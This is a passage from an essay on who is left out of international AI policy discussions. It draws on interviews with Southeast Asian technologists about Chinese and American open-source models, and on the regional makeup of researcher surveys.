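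### The rest of the world

Adding China to a discussion among Americans and Europeans brings in the second AI superpower but still leaves out the many countries that will live with the technology without building much of it. Some people in those countries think the difference between the two powers is fairly unimportant. For Lingua Sinica's China Chatbot newsletter, Alex Colville interviewed 24 people involved in technology in Southeast Asia about open-source AI. Most of them welcomed cheap models, but they saw China and the United States as competing superpowers making AI that their own countries did not control, and thought it made little difference whether the models were open or closed.

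Only one of the 24 interviewees described open-source AI as a "benefit to humanity" that challenged a closed Western approach. That person had close ties to Chinese AI companies and had attended a large gathering with them in Beijing two weeks before the interview. A Western audience that heard only Chinese speakers say that open models help poorer countries might assume that those countries agreed.

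Colville conducted few interviews and does not say how he chose the interviewees. Their sense of dependence is reasonable, though partly open to dispute. A company in Jakarta can run an open-weight model on its own computers and adapt it, and nobody in Beijing can switch it off. But the company cannot decide what the next model will be like, or whether there will be another open one.

The surveys of researchers have the same gap. The Delphi study had three participants from Latin America and two from Africa. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 714 people worked in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60 percent of them were in China or India, which leaves fewer than 300 for the other 45 countries. Organizers who count Chinese participants as a sign of global balance may not notice how few participants come from many other low- and middle-income countries.

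In terms of the worked example, American and Chinese speakers may both say 11 on questions where their countries have the same interest. Both countries gain if the rest of the world buys foreign models, and many people in both assume that someone will build more powerful ones. A Kenyan or Indonesian researcher might question that assumption, or know how a chatbot fails in a language its developers never tested. But they are less likely to know what happens inside DeepSeek or OpenAI, or to be able to stop a dangerous training run there.

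Who is missing from a discussion therefore depends on the question. A Chinese engineer probably has more to add on how to prevent loss of control than someone from a country without frontier developers, because most of the systems in question are in the United States and China. But hearing from China as well as the United States is a poor substitute for hearing from the rest of the world when the question is who should benefit from AI or bear its risks. An organizer with one free place on a panel has to choose between the two kinds of speaker, while translation, surveys and written submissions can include both.
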